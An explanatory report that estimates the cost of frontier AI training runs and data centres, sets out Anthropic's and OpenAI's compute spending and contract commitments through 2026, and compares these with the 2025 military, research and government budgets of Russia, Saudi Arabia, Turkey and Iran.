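# The Cost of a Frontier AI Training Run Compared with the Budgets of Mid-Sized States

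## How the cost of a training run is counted

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models in the world at a given date. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, build such models, and their spending has grown large enough to compare with state budgets. Whether Russia, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and Iran, which have no frontier developers of their own, could pay for such a model depends largely on which cost estimate is used. One study gives estimates of both $40 million and $800 million for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

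A frontier AI model has billions of numerical settings, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. A training run is the computation that sets them. Specialised chips pass enormous amounts of text and other data through the model, measure the error in its predictions, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce it, repeating this for weeks or months. The long first stage, pre-training, gives the model its general abilities. Post-training then shapes it for particular uses, such as answering questions or reasoning through a problem in steps. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimated that pre-training GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, cost around $200 million and post-training about $2 million. Developers have since found ways to spend far more on post-training productively.

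Engineers measure the size of a run by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. The largest known run, according to Epoch AI, produced xAI's Grok 4 and took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Developers seldom publish the figure, so larger runs may well exist. Work on this scale needs tens of thousands of chips or more, linked together for months. The chips then go on to other work for years, so an accountant can charge the model for either its share of their working life or the whole purchase. For a short run on a very large site, the full purchase price can be more than fifty times the share.

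### Four measures of cost

The narrowest measure covers the final training run, the computation that produces the released model, and excludes earlier experiments. People who quote the cost of training a model often mean this measure.

R&D compute is all the computing a developer uses for research and development. Besides the final training run, it includes experiments at various scales, the generation of synthetic data (training material produced by models), tests of ideas before the developer uses them at full scale, and models that are never released (Denain and Wu, 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*). Final runs accounted for about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024.

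Programme cost adds staff and overheads. It covers everything a frontier developer spends in a year to stay competitive, and it recurs because rivals release new models every few months. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure alone at close to $40 billion a year, based on the rate in the third quarter of 2026.

Capital cost is the money needed up front to buy the chips and build the data centre around them. A developer can avoid paying it directly by renting computing time from cloud companies, but the rent has to repay whoever paid for the chips and buildings. OpenAI rented in this way in 2024 and, according to Epoch AI, owned no significant amount of AI computing hardware.

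The relevant cost depends on what a government wants to buy. If it wants to train a single model on rented computers, it should count the final run and the experiments that lead up to it. For a national data centre, the relevant figure is the capital cost. Keeping pace with OpenAI or Anthropic requires funding a whole programme every year, and a budget that comfortably covers one final run may fall far short of that.

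### Renting the chips by the hour

The simplest way to price a run is to suppose that the developer rents everything. Denain and Wu use this formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Peak FLOP per second is one chip's theoretical maximum speed. Utilisation is the fraction of that peak the run achieves. It is always well below one because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. The 3,600 converts the rate from per second to per hour. The bracket therefore gives the useful work one chip does in an hour, and dividing the size of the run by it gives the number of chip-hours to pay for.

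A hypothetical training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP illustrates the calculation. It uses chips comparable to Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, each with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second. At 35% utilisation, one chip performs about 1.25 × 10^18 operations an hour, so the run would take about 400 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $0.8 billion. A cluster of 100,000 such chips would finish it in about five and a half months.

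Both utilisation and the hourly price of chips are uncertain. Denain and Wu allow for utilisation between 15% and 35% and prices between $1.50 and $3.00 an hour, which puts the cost of the same run between $0.6 billion and $2.8 billion (arithmetic). The lower end of their utilisation range reflects the H800, a variant of the H100 with slower links between chips, so a buyer of full H100s should achieve more than 15%. They assume still lower utilisation for reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which the model spends much of its time generating answers. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* records a rise in the price of one-year H100 contracts from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, which would raise the cost in the illustration from about $0.7 billion to about $0.9 billion (arithmetic).

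The illustration uses Grok 4's size, so it can be checked against estimates for that model. Epoch AI used xAI's public statements to estimate that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million. A separate calculation, based on the purchased chips' loss in value plus electricity, also gave $490 million. The illustration's figure is higher because it assumes less efficient use of the chips. A total of 246 million hours would imply that xAI achieved about 57% of the H100's peak performance (calculated), or that it did part of the arithmetic in a less precise number format, which the chip handles faster. Epoch AI cautions that xAI's statements are often vague. A reasonable estimate for a final run of this size on H100s is between $0.5 billion and $0.8 billion.

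When the number of chips and the length of the run are better known than the FLOP, an analyst can calculate chip-hours directly by multiplying the two. Epoch AI did this for GPT-4.5, using ranges of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, 90 to 165 days, and $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the low ends together gives about $130 million, and the high ends about $1.2 billion. Few outside estimates of a frontier run's cost are precise enough to justify more than one significant figure.

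### Charging a run for the wear on owned chips

Most work on the history of training costs draws on *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* by Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024). They covered 41 models released by the end of 2023, each among the ten most compute-intensive when it came out. For their preferred estimate, they assumed that the developer owned its hardware.

Their method begins with the purchase price. To the chip itself they add the rest of the server and the networking between servers, which together roughly double the bill. Next comes depreciation. AI chips lose value mainly because newer ones do more work per dollar, and Cottier and colleagues set the loss at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, so that a chip is worth about 72% of its price after one year. The run then bears whatever value the hardware loses while it is in progress:

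amortised cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

Here 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and 0.32 is the 0.14 rate converted for use in this formula. At that rate, a three-month run uses up about 8% of the hardware's value at the start of the run. Electricity is an additional cost.

The price of GPT-4 depends on how the hardware is counted. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware cost $800 million to acquire, while the amortised cost of the final run, which includes only hardware wear and energy, was $40 million. Across their data, acquisition costs are ten to a hundred times the amortised cost.

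Cottier and colleagues found that the amortised cost of frontier runs had grown by 2.4 times a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Using public cloud prices instead gave nearly the same growth, 2.5 times a year, but costs about twice as high on average. They prefer the amortised figures because large developers own their chips or rent them at better rates under private agreements. A newcomer without such agreements might plan better with the cloud figures. The logbook of Meta's OPT-175B, a 2022 model and one of the few with a known bill, implies a cost of $1.98 million, which is closer to the cloud estimate of $1.5 million than to the amortised estimate of $0.7 million.

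For four models (GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra) the study went beyond the final run to the whole of development, people included.

| Share of development cost | Staff equity included | Staff equity excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 47–64% | 61–76% |
| Research and engineering staff | 29–49% | 19–33% |
| Energy | 2–6% | 2–7% |

The staff figures involve much guesswork. Cottier and colleagues counted the listed contributors to each model (25 for GPT-3 and 284 for GPT-4) and, for most models, assumed that a typical contributor gave about a fifth of their time, at a median compensation of $330,000 a year. They also assumed that development as a whole used 1.2 to 4 times as much computing as the final run. This raises the hardware cost of GPT-4 from about $40 million for the final run to $90 million for the whole project. The multiplier looks low compared with later evidence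 on OpenAI's spending in 2024.

These figures cover a period that ended in 2023. Extrapolating from it, Cottier and colleagues expected the most expensive run to cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. Epoch AI now gives a faster growth rate for training costs, 3.5 times a year. Over four years, that rate multiplies a cost by about 150, compared with about 33 at the earlier rate of 2.4 times a year. The 2024 study also left out the data centre building, the purchase of training data and the interest on any loan. A state that means to own its machines has to count the building and the loan, which a company with a cloud contract can ignore, at least as separate items.

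### Owning a gigawatt of computing

In May 2026 Amelia Michael and Ben Cottier of Epoch AI published a cost model that includes the building and the financing. It describes a typical American data centre owned and operated by a giant cloud company and filled with Nvidia's GB200 systems, the generation after the H100. Its computing equipment can draw one gigawatt of power. Such a site costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate.

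Electricity is the largest part of the running cost. Calculated from the inputs Epoch AI lists (8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, equipment drawing 71% of its capacity on average, and 14% extra for cooling and power conversion), the yearly bill is about $0.6 billion. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, an Investing.com article on estimates by the brokerage Bernstein, also describes operating costs as small compared with capital costs, and power as the largest operating cost. Cheap energy therefore gives oil and gas producers less of an advantage than they might hope.

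To add a purchase to a yearly bill, Epoch AI converts it into equal annual payments with a capital recovery factor. The standard formula is the one that banks use for a fixed-rate mortgage:

capital recovery factor = r(1 + r)^n ÷ ((1 + r)^n − 1)

where r is the discount rate, the yearly return that investors or lenders expect on their money, and n is the number of years the asset lasts. Epoch AI arrives at a factor of 0.24 for servers and networks and 0.13 for the facility, which lasts longer. Every $1 billion of servers thus costs $240 million a year. The published totals imply that about $24 billion of the $38 billion goes on servers and networks and about $14 billion on everything else (arithmetic). Adding the annual payments to the running costs gives $8.5 billion a year, of which servers alone make up 60%.

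That total depends heavily on how long the chips stay worth running. Epoch AI's yearly cost rises to about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts three years and falls to about $7 billion if it lasts seven. At an illustrative discount rate of 8%, the formula gives 0.39 for a three-year life and 0.19 for a seven-year one (arithmetic). The total also depends on the cost of capital, for which Epoch AI uses the average for American computer services firms. For equipment with a five-year life, borrowing at 15% instead of 8% raises the factor from 0.25 to 0.30 (arithmetic). On $24 billion of equipment, that adds more than $1 billion a year, well above what free electricity would save.

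A training run that occupies the whole site for three months accounts for a quarter of the site's yearly cost, or about $2.1 billion (arithmetic). With the other two lifespans, it would cost $1.8 billion or $3.3 billion. But the owner must raise $38 billion before the run can start, which is eighteen times the $2.1 billion figure. A one-month run on the same site would cost $0.7 billion, and the upfront sum would be 54 times that (arithmetic). In the period that Cottier and colleagues studied, the median run lasted about 33 days.

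The $2.1 billion pays for a much larger run than the $0.8 billion in the rental illustration. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) projected that Colossus 2, an xAI site of roughly this class, would hold the equivalent of 1.4 million H100s. Three months of that capacity at 35% utilisation would provide nearly 4 × 10^27 FLOP, seven or eight times the compute used to train Grok 4 (arithmetic).

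The low amortised price also depends on the site being used for the other nine months of the year. A cloud company uses that time to run customers' work or train its own next model. A state that built the site for a single model and had nothing else to run on it would still bear the full $8.5 billion for the year, and most of the cost for later years, minus whatever it could sell the used chips for.

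Estimates of the capital cost vary, partly because a gigawatt can refer to server power or to total facility power. In November 2025 Epoch AI estimated $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. Its estimate per gigawatt of total facility power was lower, at about $30 billion, because that measure also counts cooling and other overheads, so each gigawatt supports fewer servers. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts the buildings and equipment of OpenAI's Stargate Abilene site in Texas at $32 billion. The $38 billion figure is near the middle of this range.

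### The assumption that chips are on open sale

The prices so far are what an American company pays. Applying them to Russia, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and Iran means assuming, for the sake of argument, that each state can buy or rent as many advanced chips as it can afford, on the same terms as everyone else.

The United States restricts exports of the most capable AI chips, and Western sanctions block most legal trade in advanced technology with Russia and Iran. The assumption ignores these barriers and the costs they create, such as the margins of smugglers and middlemen and the risk that a supplier stops repairing the machines. It is plainly untrue for Russia and Iran, but it is useful for separating what a state cannot afford from what others will not sell to it.

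Even if AI chips were sold openly, a state would have to wait for them. SemiAnalysis found that on-demand rental capacity for every type of AI chip was sold out in early 2026, and that customers kept the capacity they had despite higher prices. A state's construction costs, taxes and wages would also differ from the American averages in Epoch AI's model, so $38 billion is only a first approximation for a site outside Riyadh or Ankara. The large American sites that Epoch AI tracked in 2025 took between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt of total power. At that pace, a state that broke ground at the end of 2026 would reach a gigawatt between the end of 2027 and the middle of 2030.

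## What frontier developers spent and committed, 2024 to 2027

Company accounts show how much computing a frontier developer buys at these prices. Until October 2026, outsiders had to work this out from leaks and estimates. On 26 October, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, filed a prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public in the United States. The prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), is the fullest account so far of one developer's costs. A week later, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) added third-quarter figures.

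American rules require a prospectus to contain audited accounts for full years but allow unaudited accounts for part of a year. Anthropic's revenue and operating losses for 2024 and 2025 are therefore audited. Its 2026 figures are unaudited, though the company is legally liable for them. OpenAI has not published its accounts, so outsiders know about its finances only from a leak, press reports and statements by its executives.

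### What Anthropic spent

Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $433 million in 2023, according to Epoch AI. For 2024, CNA's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) lists revenue of $386 million and an operating loss of $2.98 billion. Adding the two gives operating expenses of about $3.4 billion, so Anthropic's compute bill must have been smaller than that.

In 2025 revenue rose to $4.59 billion and the operating loss to $8.06 billion, which implies operating expenses of $12.65 billion. Compute and infrastructure accounted for $7.3 billion of this, or 58%, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi, a newsletter on AI. Compute spending was $2.3 billion in the first half of the year, which leaves about $5 billion for the second.

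These numbers supersede Anthropic's own projections from December 2025, which The Information, a technology news site, reported and Epoch AI had relied on. The company then expected revenue of $4.5 billion and a loss of $5.2 billion before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, implying spending of $9.7 billion. It projected $4.1 billion for training and $2.7 billion for inference, the running of finished models. Their sum of $6.8 billion was close to the compute costs that Anthropic later filed, but total expenses were about $3 billion higher than projected. Part of that gap may be definitional, since the projected loss excludes depreciation.

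In the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure, more than in all of 2025. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), $2.38 billion of this, or 27%, went to serving paying customers. The article estimates that free access to Claude cost at most $640 million, which leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models. The split is partly an accounting choice, because Anthropic runs its chips as a single pool and does not disclose how it divides the cost between uses.

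That $5.93 billion is a fair estimate of what a current frontier developer spends on R&D compute. Annualized, it is about $12 billion, most of which a developer would still need to spend if it had no customers.

Spending then jumped again. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter alone (The Tribune, *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*, 2026). About $5 billion of that went on capacity under short-term commitments. The company said such capacity "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year deals (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). A state that wanted to start training quickly would be buying in the same expensive short-term market.

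Operating expenses for the quarter were $17.5 billion, including $2 billion of non-cash charges for a program that matches employees' donations. If fourth-quarter spending equals the third quarter's, Anthropic will have spent a calculated total of about $52 billion in 2026, including about $29 billion on compute. Each figure is roughly four times its 2025 equivalent.

### What OpenAI spent and plans to spend

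OpenAI spends more than Anthropic, but the evidence for its spending is weaker. Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024. Final training runs took about a tenth of that, so they cost roughly $0.5 billion for the whole year.

OpenAI's leaked audited accounts for 2025 show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. Close to half of the costs went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute. Ed Zitron reported the accounts and the Financial Times verified them, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors.

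Epoch AI (2026) reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, citing testimony by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. He described this as triple the 2025 level, which implies about $17 billion for 2025. The leaked accounts fit this loosely, since half of $34 billion is also $17 billion, but some of the payments to Microsoft may have been for other things, and OpenAI has other suppliers. The $50 billion is planned spending, and it includes the computing that serves ChatGPT's users as well as research and training.

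The table sets the figures side by side, in billions of dollars.

| Period | Developer | Compute | Operating expenses | Revenue | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Anthropic | below 3.4 | 3.4 | 0.39 | Audited; compute is only a ceiling |
| 2024 | OpenAI | about 5 (R&D only) | – | – | Outside estimate |
| 2025 | Anthropic | 7.3 | 12.65 | 4.59 | Audited totals; compute as reported from the prospectus |
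| 2025 | OpenAI | about 17 | 34 | 13.07 | Leaked audited totals; compute inferred |
| First half of 2026 | Anthropic | 8.95 | 17.0 | 16.3 | Company filing for part of a year |
| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | 9.9 | 17.5 | 17.0 | Company filing for part of a year |
| 2026 | OpenAI | about 50 | – | – | Executive's statement of a plan |

### Single runs in 2025 and 2026

None of these accounts gives the cost of training a single model. The best estimates for 2025 are still Epoch AI's, at around $200 million for GPT-4.5 and $490 million for Grok 4. Anthropic has not disclosed the cost per run for its 2026 models, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, and outsiders cannot infer it from a shared pool of chips.

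Anthropic's half-year accounts allow a rough estimate of the cost of final training runs. If these runs took a tenth of its $5.93 billion in R&D spending, as at OpenAI in 2024, they cost about $0.6 billion in total over the six months. If they took as much as half, the total was about $3 billion. Anthropic releases several models a year, so the average run would have cost less than the total in either case. The one-tenth share comes from a different company two years earlier, and Anthropic's R&D figure includes an unknown amount of everyday use of Claude by its own staff. A flagship run in 2026 probably cost between a few hundred million dollars and two or three billion, and the public evidence does not support a more precise estimate.

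Even the top of that range is small compared with other costs. Anthropic's operating expenses in the third quarter were nearly six times the cost of a $3 billion run (calculated).

### Headline totals and binding commitments

Developers have to reserve computing capacity years before they use it, and Anthropic has committed far more than it has spent. Journalists totaled these commitments differently after the October filing. The Wall Street Journal counted around $450 billion of cloud agreements over the next seven to ten years. *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*, by Muppidi and Hirsch, cites a New York Times tally of up to $807 billion, which also includes leases and estimates.

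The November amendment gave the company's own total, $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) notes that this total excludes arrangements with no fixed dollar amount. Anthropic expects that it may pay another $150 billion to $175 billion under those arrangements.

CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) reports that $69.8 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, and a total of $447.5 billion before the end of 2030. These figures imply average payments of about $116 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. The other half of the headline total falls due after 2030.

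The contracts also differ in how firmly they bind Anthropic. The table uses the terms that Tom's Hardware compiled from the October filing. TPUs are AI chips that Google designed.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (TPU leases) | About $161.2 billion | Five-year leases | No, except on default |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | To July 2033 | No, except on Google's serious breach |
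| Amazon | At least $110 billion | To April 2036 | No, except on Amazon's serious breach |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | To May 2033 | No, except on serious breach or for capacity not delivered |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice after early 2027 |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | Only in limited cases; pays only for capacity delivered |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | Partly; $34.9 billion can lapse if Lambda does not secure its site in time |
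| Google and other TPU providers | $125–150 billion, estimated | Delivery 2028–2031 | Not stated; payment depends on the capacity made available |
| AMD | Over $20 billion expected | From 2027 | No, except on AMD's serious breach; no fixed amount |

The agreements with Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft are the hardest to get out of. They add up to about $431 billion (arithmetic), a little over half of the table's total. Anthropic must pay the Google and Amazon minimums whether or not it uses the machines.

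Anthropic's contract with SpaceXAI, the company that built the Colossus data centres, is at the other extreme. It costs about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. The periods in which neither side can cancel end in January and March 2027. If Anthropic gave notice at the first opportunity, it would be out of the contract by about the end of June. By this report's calculation, it would have paid roughly $20 billion from December onwards, a sixth of the contract's headline figure.

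These terms matter to a government that hopes to rent computing capacity instead of building its own. The lower prices go to buyers who commit to paying for years, even if their plans change. A buyer who wants to be able to stop after one model has to use the short-term market, where Anthropic found capacity much more expensive.

### The largest sites and the companies that pay for them

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware, so most of its capital cost appears in the accounts of cloud companies, chip suppliers and lenders.

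In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre in operation, at about 946 megawatts. At Epoch AI's average prices, the cost of a site that size works out at $28 billion to $36 billion, depending on whether the power figure covers the whole facility or only the computing equipment. Epoch AI projected about 1.4 million H100-equivalents for Colossus 2, and estimated that all of OpenAI's data centres together had about 1.7 million around the end of 2025. One such site could therefore give a state nearly as much computing capacity as OpenAI had then, but the leading developers would have more by the time the state had built it.

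The capacity due in 2027 is larger again. At the full monthly rate, Anthropic's payments to SpaceXAI come to about $37 billion a year, enough to cover more than four one-gigawatt sites at $8.5 billion a year each. The capacity Anthropic is renting is probably smaller, because the rent includes the landlord's profit. At $38 billion per gigawatt, a two-gigawatt site would cost $76 billion to build. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), the largest developers are planning deployments that cost tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, well beyond their current profits.

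Lenders now finance spending on this scale. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) describes an arrangement in which a company set up for the purpose borrows money, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, backs the debt. The first such deal, called Big Sky, raised $35 billion, about the price of a Colossus 2. Broadcom announced another, worth $63 billion, on the day Anthropic filed its prospectus. Anthropic is not the borrower, but it must pay the rent that services the loans.

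The cloud companies invest even more. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put their expected capital spending for 2026 at nearly $700 billion. After the first-quarter results, the Financial Times counted about $725 billion in planned spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, up from $410 billion in 2025. Actual spending was broadly in line with those plans. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) gives $156.1 billion for the first quarter, up from $140.6 billion in the previous quarter.

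Those totals cover more than frontier AI, so they should not be used as its price in a comparison with a state's budget. Part of the money goes on leases, power contracts and the upkeep of existing systems, as Axios points out, and the companies also serve many customers who never train a frontier model. Epoch AI thinks most AI computing probably does not go to frontier AI. The capital spending still matters to a newcomer because it shows who else is buying chips. The companies' $700 billion would pay for about eighteen one-gigawatt sites (our arithmetic), so a state ordering one would be a relatively small customer.

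### Gross cost, net cost and who pays

Anthropic's operating expenses in the first half of 2026 were $17.0 billion. Its revenue was $16.3 billion, about fourteen times the figure for the same period of 2025, leaving an operating loss of $693 million. The operating expenses are the gross cost of the programme, and the operating loss is the net cost, which Anthropic had to fund from sources other than its customers.

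In 2025, revenue covered 36% of Anthropic's operating expenses and 38% of OpenAI's (calculated), and investors or lenders had to supply the rest. By August 2026, OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $40 billion a year, according to Epoch AI (2026). That was still less than the $50 billion OpenAI planned to spend on compute alone.

Anthropic's far larger net loss, $80.7 billion for the half-year, is a misleading measure of what it spent on AI. About $72.4 billion of it came from convertible notes, which are loans that investors can swap for shares, and similar instruments. As Anthropic's valuation rose, so did the value of what it owed those investors, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and still held $131.7 billion. After five years of work on frontier models, it had therefore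 used less than $10 billion of its investors' money, net of what customers had paid.

Investors are funding future spending. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its November listing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Amazon and Google are among Anthropic's largest shareholders and also rent computing to it, so some of the money they invest returns to them as rent.

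A state without paying customers would face something much closer to the gross cost, though it could drop some items. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving its customers and $3.2 billion on sales, marketing and fees to partners such as the cloud companies that resell Claude. Without those, its expenses would have been about $11.4 billion for the half-year, or roughly $23 billion annualized. That is about sixteen times its operating loss. The figure only approximates what a state would pay, because it includes share-based pay, which costs Anthropic no cash, and because Anthropic was already growing fast. The equivalent figure was probably higher by the third quarter.

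A state could try to earn some of this money back, as Anthropic does, by selling its model at home and abroad, but revenue on this scale seems to depend on having one of the best models available. Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from about 144% in the second quarter of 2026 to 47% in the third, and thezvi attributes part of the slowdown to a period in which its models compared less well with its rivals'. Many customers have no long-term contract, so they can switch quickly. A state-backed developer a year behind the leaders would have to compete with better models from companies that are already cutting their prices.

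Even Anthropic has little room for error. In the third quarter its revenue was running at a calculated $68 billion a year, slightly less than the $69.8 billion in contract payments due over the following twelve months. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that misjudging the rate of growth by a single year could bankrupt the company. A government that signed similar contracts would be less likely to go bankrupt, but it would have to start making the payments from its budget in the first year.

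## The budgets of Russia, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and Iran, and how they compare

Those payments would come out of budgets of very different sizes. Russia spent about 26 times as much on its armed forces in 2025 as Iran did (arithmetic), so a training run that would be a negligible expense for Russia would be a serious one for Iran. Saudi Arabia and Turkey lie in between, and which of them ranks higher depends on whether the comparison uses military or research spending.

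Defence budgets and research spending are both useful comparisons. A government that treats AI as a matter of national security would probably look to its defence budget first, and in all four states that budget is much larger than what the government itself spends on science. Research spending is more similar to an AI programme, since it pays for scientists, laboratories and equipment.

### Military expenditure in 2025

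The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) applies one definition of military spending to every country and converts at market exchange rates. It estimates that Russia spent $190 billion on its military in 2025, or 7.5% of GDP, more than any country except the United States and China. Saudi Arabia spent an estimated $83.2 billion (6.5% of GDP), Turkey $30.0 billion (1.9%) and Iran $7.4 billion (2.1%). The Iranian figure is the least reliable of the four. In SIPRI's *Global military spending rise continues as European and Asian expenditures surge* (2026), SIPRI researcher Zubaida Karim warns that official figures "almost certainly understate" what Iran spends.

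Dividing each country's military spending by its share of GDP gives a GDP of about $2.5 trillion for Russia, $1.6 trillion for Turkey, $1.3 trillion for Saudi Arabia and $350 billion for Iran. Turkey has a bigger economy than Saudi Arabia but spends little more than a third as much on its military. If Turkey and Iran spent the same share of GDP on defence as Russia does, Turkey would spend about $118 billion a year and Iran about $26 billion. Iran's spending would still be less than the $38 billion cost of a one-gigawatt data centre.

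### Research and development

Gross domestic expenditure on research and development (GERD) is the total that government, firms and universities spend on research inside a country. National statistics offices report it in local currency, and converting it into dollars causes most of the difficulty in comparing the four states.

Turkey's figure is the most straightforward. The national statistics office put gross domestic expenditure on R&D (GERD) at 980.4 billion lira in 2025, or 1.55% of GDP, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye’s R&D expenditure rises to 980 billion liras in 2025*. *Türkiye Ar-Ge'de rekor kırdı* (Karahan, 2026) reports that the industry minister, Mehmet Fatih Kacır, gave the total as $24.8 billion, which implies a rate of about 39.5 lira to the dollar. Companies funded 52.5% of the total and general government 31.1%, according to Sabah's *Türkiye'nin Ar-Ge harcaması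 980 milyar lirayı aştı! İstanbul ve Ankara öne çıktı*. The government's share works out to about $7.7 billion.

Russia spends almost the same amount on science, but the state pays for most of it. Kommersant's *В финансировании науки — без перемен* (2026) cites an estimate by the Higher School of Economics, a Moscow university, that spending in 2025 was 2.145 trillion roubles, or 1% of GDP. That is about $25 billion at market rates, using the GDP implied by SIPRI's figures. The state funded 63.4% of this, or about $16 billion. About a trillion roubles (roughly $12 billion) of the state's money came from the federal budget, according to Kommersant's *В финансировании науки в РФ снижается доля госрасходов*. United24 Media, an outlet backed by the Ukrainian government, puts federal spending at $9.2 billion in 2024, though it seems to count only civilian science.

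Saudi Arabia's R&D spending is growing fast from a much lower base. Its GERD rose 17% in 2025 to SR34.51 billion ($9.2 billion), or 0.72% of GDP, according to official statistics reported in *Saudi Arabia's R&D spending rises 17% to $9.2bn* (Walid, 2026). The government funded 47.1% of this, which works out to about $4.3 billion, down from a 53.2% share in 2024 (Saudi Gazette). Most of the growth came from business, but business and state spending are hard to separate because the government controls Saudi Aramco, the national oil company.

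Iran has published no comparable figure for 2025. The latest World Bank figure, reported in Trading Economics' *Iran*, puts gross domestic expenditure on R&D (GERD) at 0.727% of GDP in 2021. If that share has held, GERD now works out to about $2.6 billion at market exchange rates. Iranian officials give much larger amounts. ANA's *Iran Ranks 29th Worldwide in Gross Domestic R&D Expenditure* (2024) quotes one who put it at $9.3 billion and 0.85% of GDP, without giving the conversion rate. Those two numbers imply an economy of about $1.1 trillion, three times the size that SIPRI's data imply, so the $9.3 billion figure doesn't show what Iran could spend on imported chips.

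The government's part of Iranian research spending is even harder to determine. In November 2026 the science minister, Hossein Simaei Sarraf, complained that science institutions received only about 0.23% of GDP, which works out to about $0.8 billion. Iran's current development plan sets a target of 2% of GDP for research, according to Young Journalists Club's *وزیر علوم از کاهش سهم نهاد علم در بودجه عمومی انتقاد کرد*. Meeting that target would take about $7 billion a year, less than the $8.5 billion cost of owning and running a one-gigawatt site.

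### Total government spending

Without raising taxes or borrowing more, a state could redirect at most its total government spending. SIPRI found that the military accounted for 20% of Russian government spending in 2025, the highest share SIPRI has recorded for the country, which implies total spending of about $950 billion.

Turkey's central government spent 253.5 billion lira on research in 2025, or 1.58% of its budget, according to Haberler's *2025'te Ar-Ge harcaması 253,5 milyar TL, bütçe oranı %1,58* (2026). The whole budget was therefore about 16 trillion lira, or just over $400 billion. The Saudi finance ministry budgeted SR1,285 billion, about $343 billion, for government spending in 2025.

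Remarks by Iran's science minister allow a rough estimate of the country's budget. He said science institutions' share of the public budget had fallen from 3.3% to 2.2%. If 2.2% of the budget equals 0.23% of GDP, the budget is about a tenth of GDP, or $37 billion. This estimate could easily be off by a third or more, because the 2.2% and 0.23% figures may refer to different years and the public budget leaves out state companies and much of the oil money.

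The table collects the figures for 2025, in billions of dollars at market exchange rates. All the amounts that begin with "about" are arithmetic.

| | Russia | Saudi Arabia | Turkey | Iran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military expenditure | 190 | 83.2 | 30.0 | 7.4 |
| GERD | about 25 | 9.2 | 24.8 | about 2.6 |
| Government-funded part of GERD | about 16 | about 4.3 | about 7.7 | unknown; about 0.8 for science institutions |
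| Total government spending | about 950 | about 343 (budgeted) | about 406 (central government only) | about 37 |

### Wages, pensions and a war

Much of this money is already committed. A defence ministry can delay an aircraft order to pay for chips, but it cannot easily stop paying its soldiers. SIPRI's definition of military expenditure covers salaries, the pensions and social services of military personnel, fuel, repairs, construction, research and foreign military aid, as well as weapons. SIPRI discourages the phrase "arms spending" because weapons are usually only a minority of the total.

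Turkey's special fund for its domestic arms industry gives some idea of how much money is left for technology. The fund accounted for 22% of the country's military expenditure in 2025, which works out to about $6.6 billion. That would pay for six training runs at $1 billion each. A one-gigawatt data centre would take up the whole fund for almost six years.

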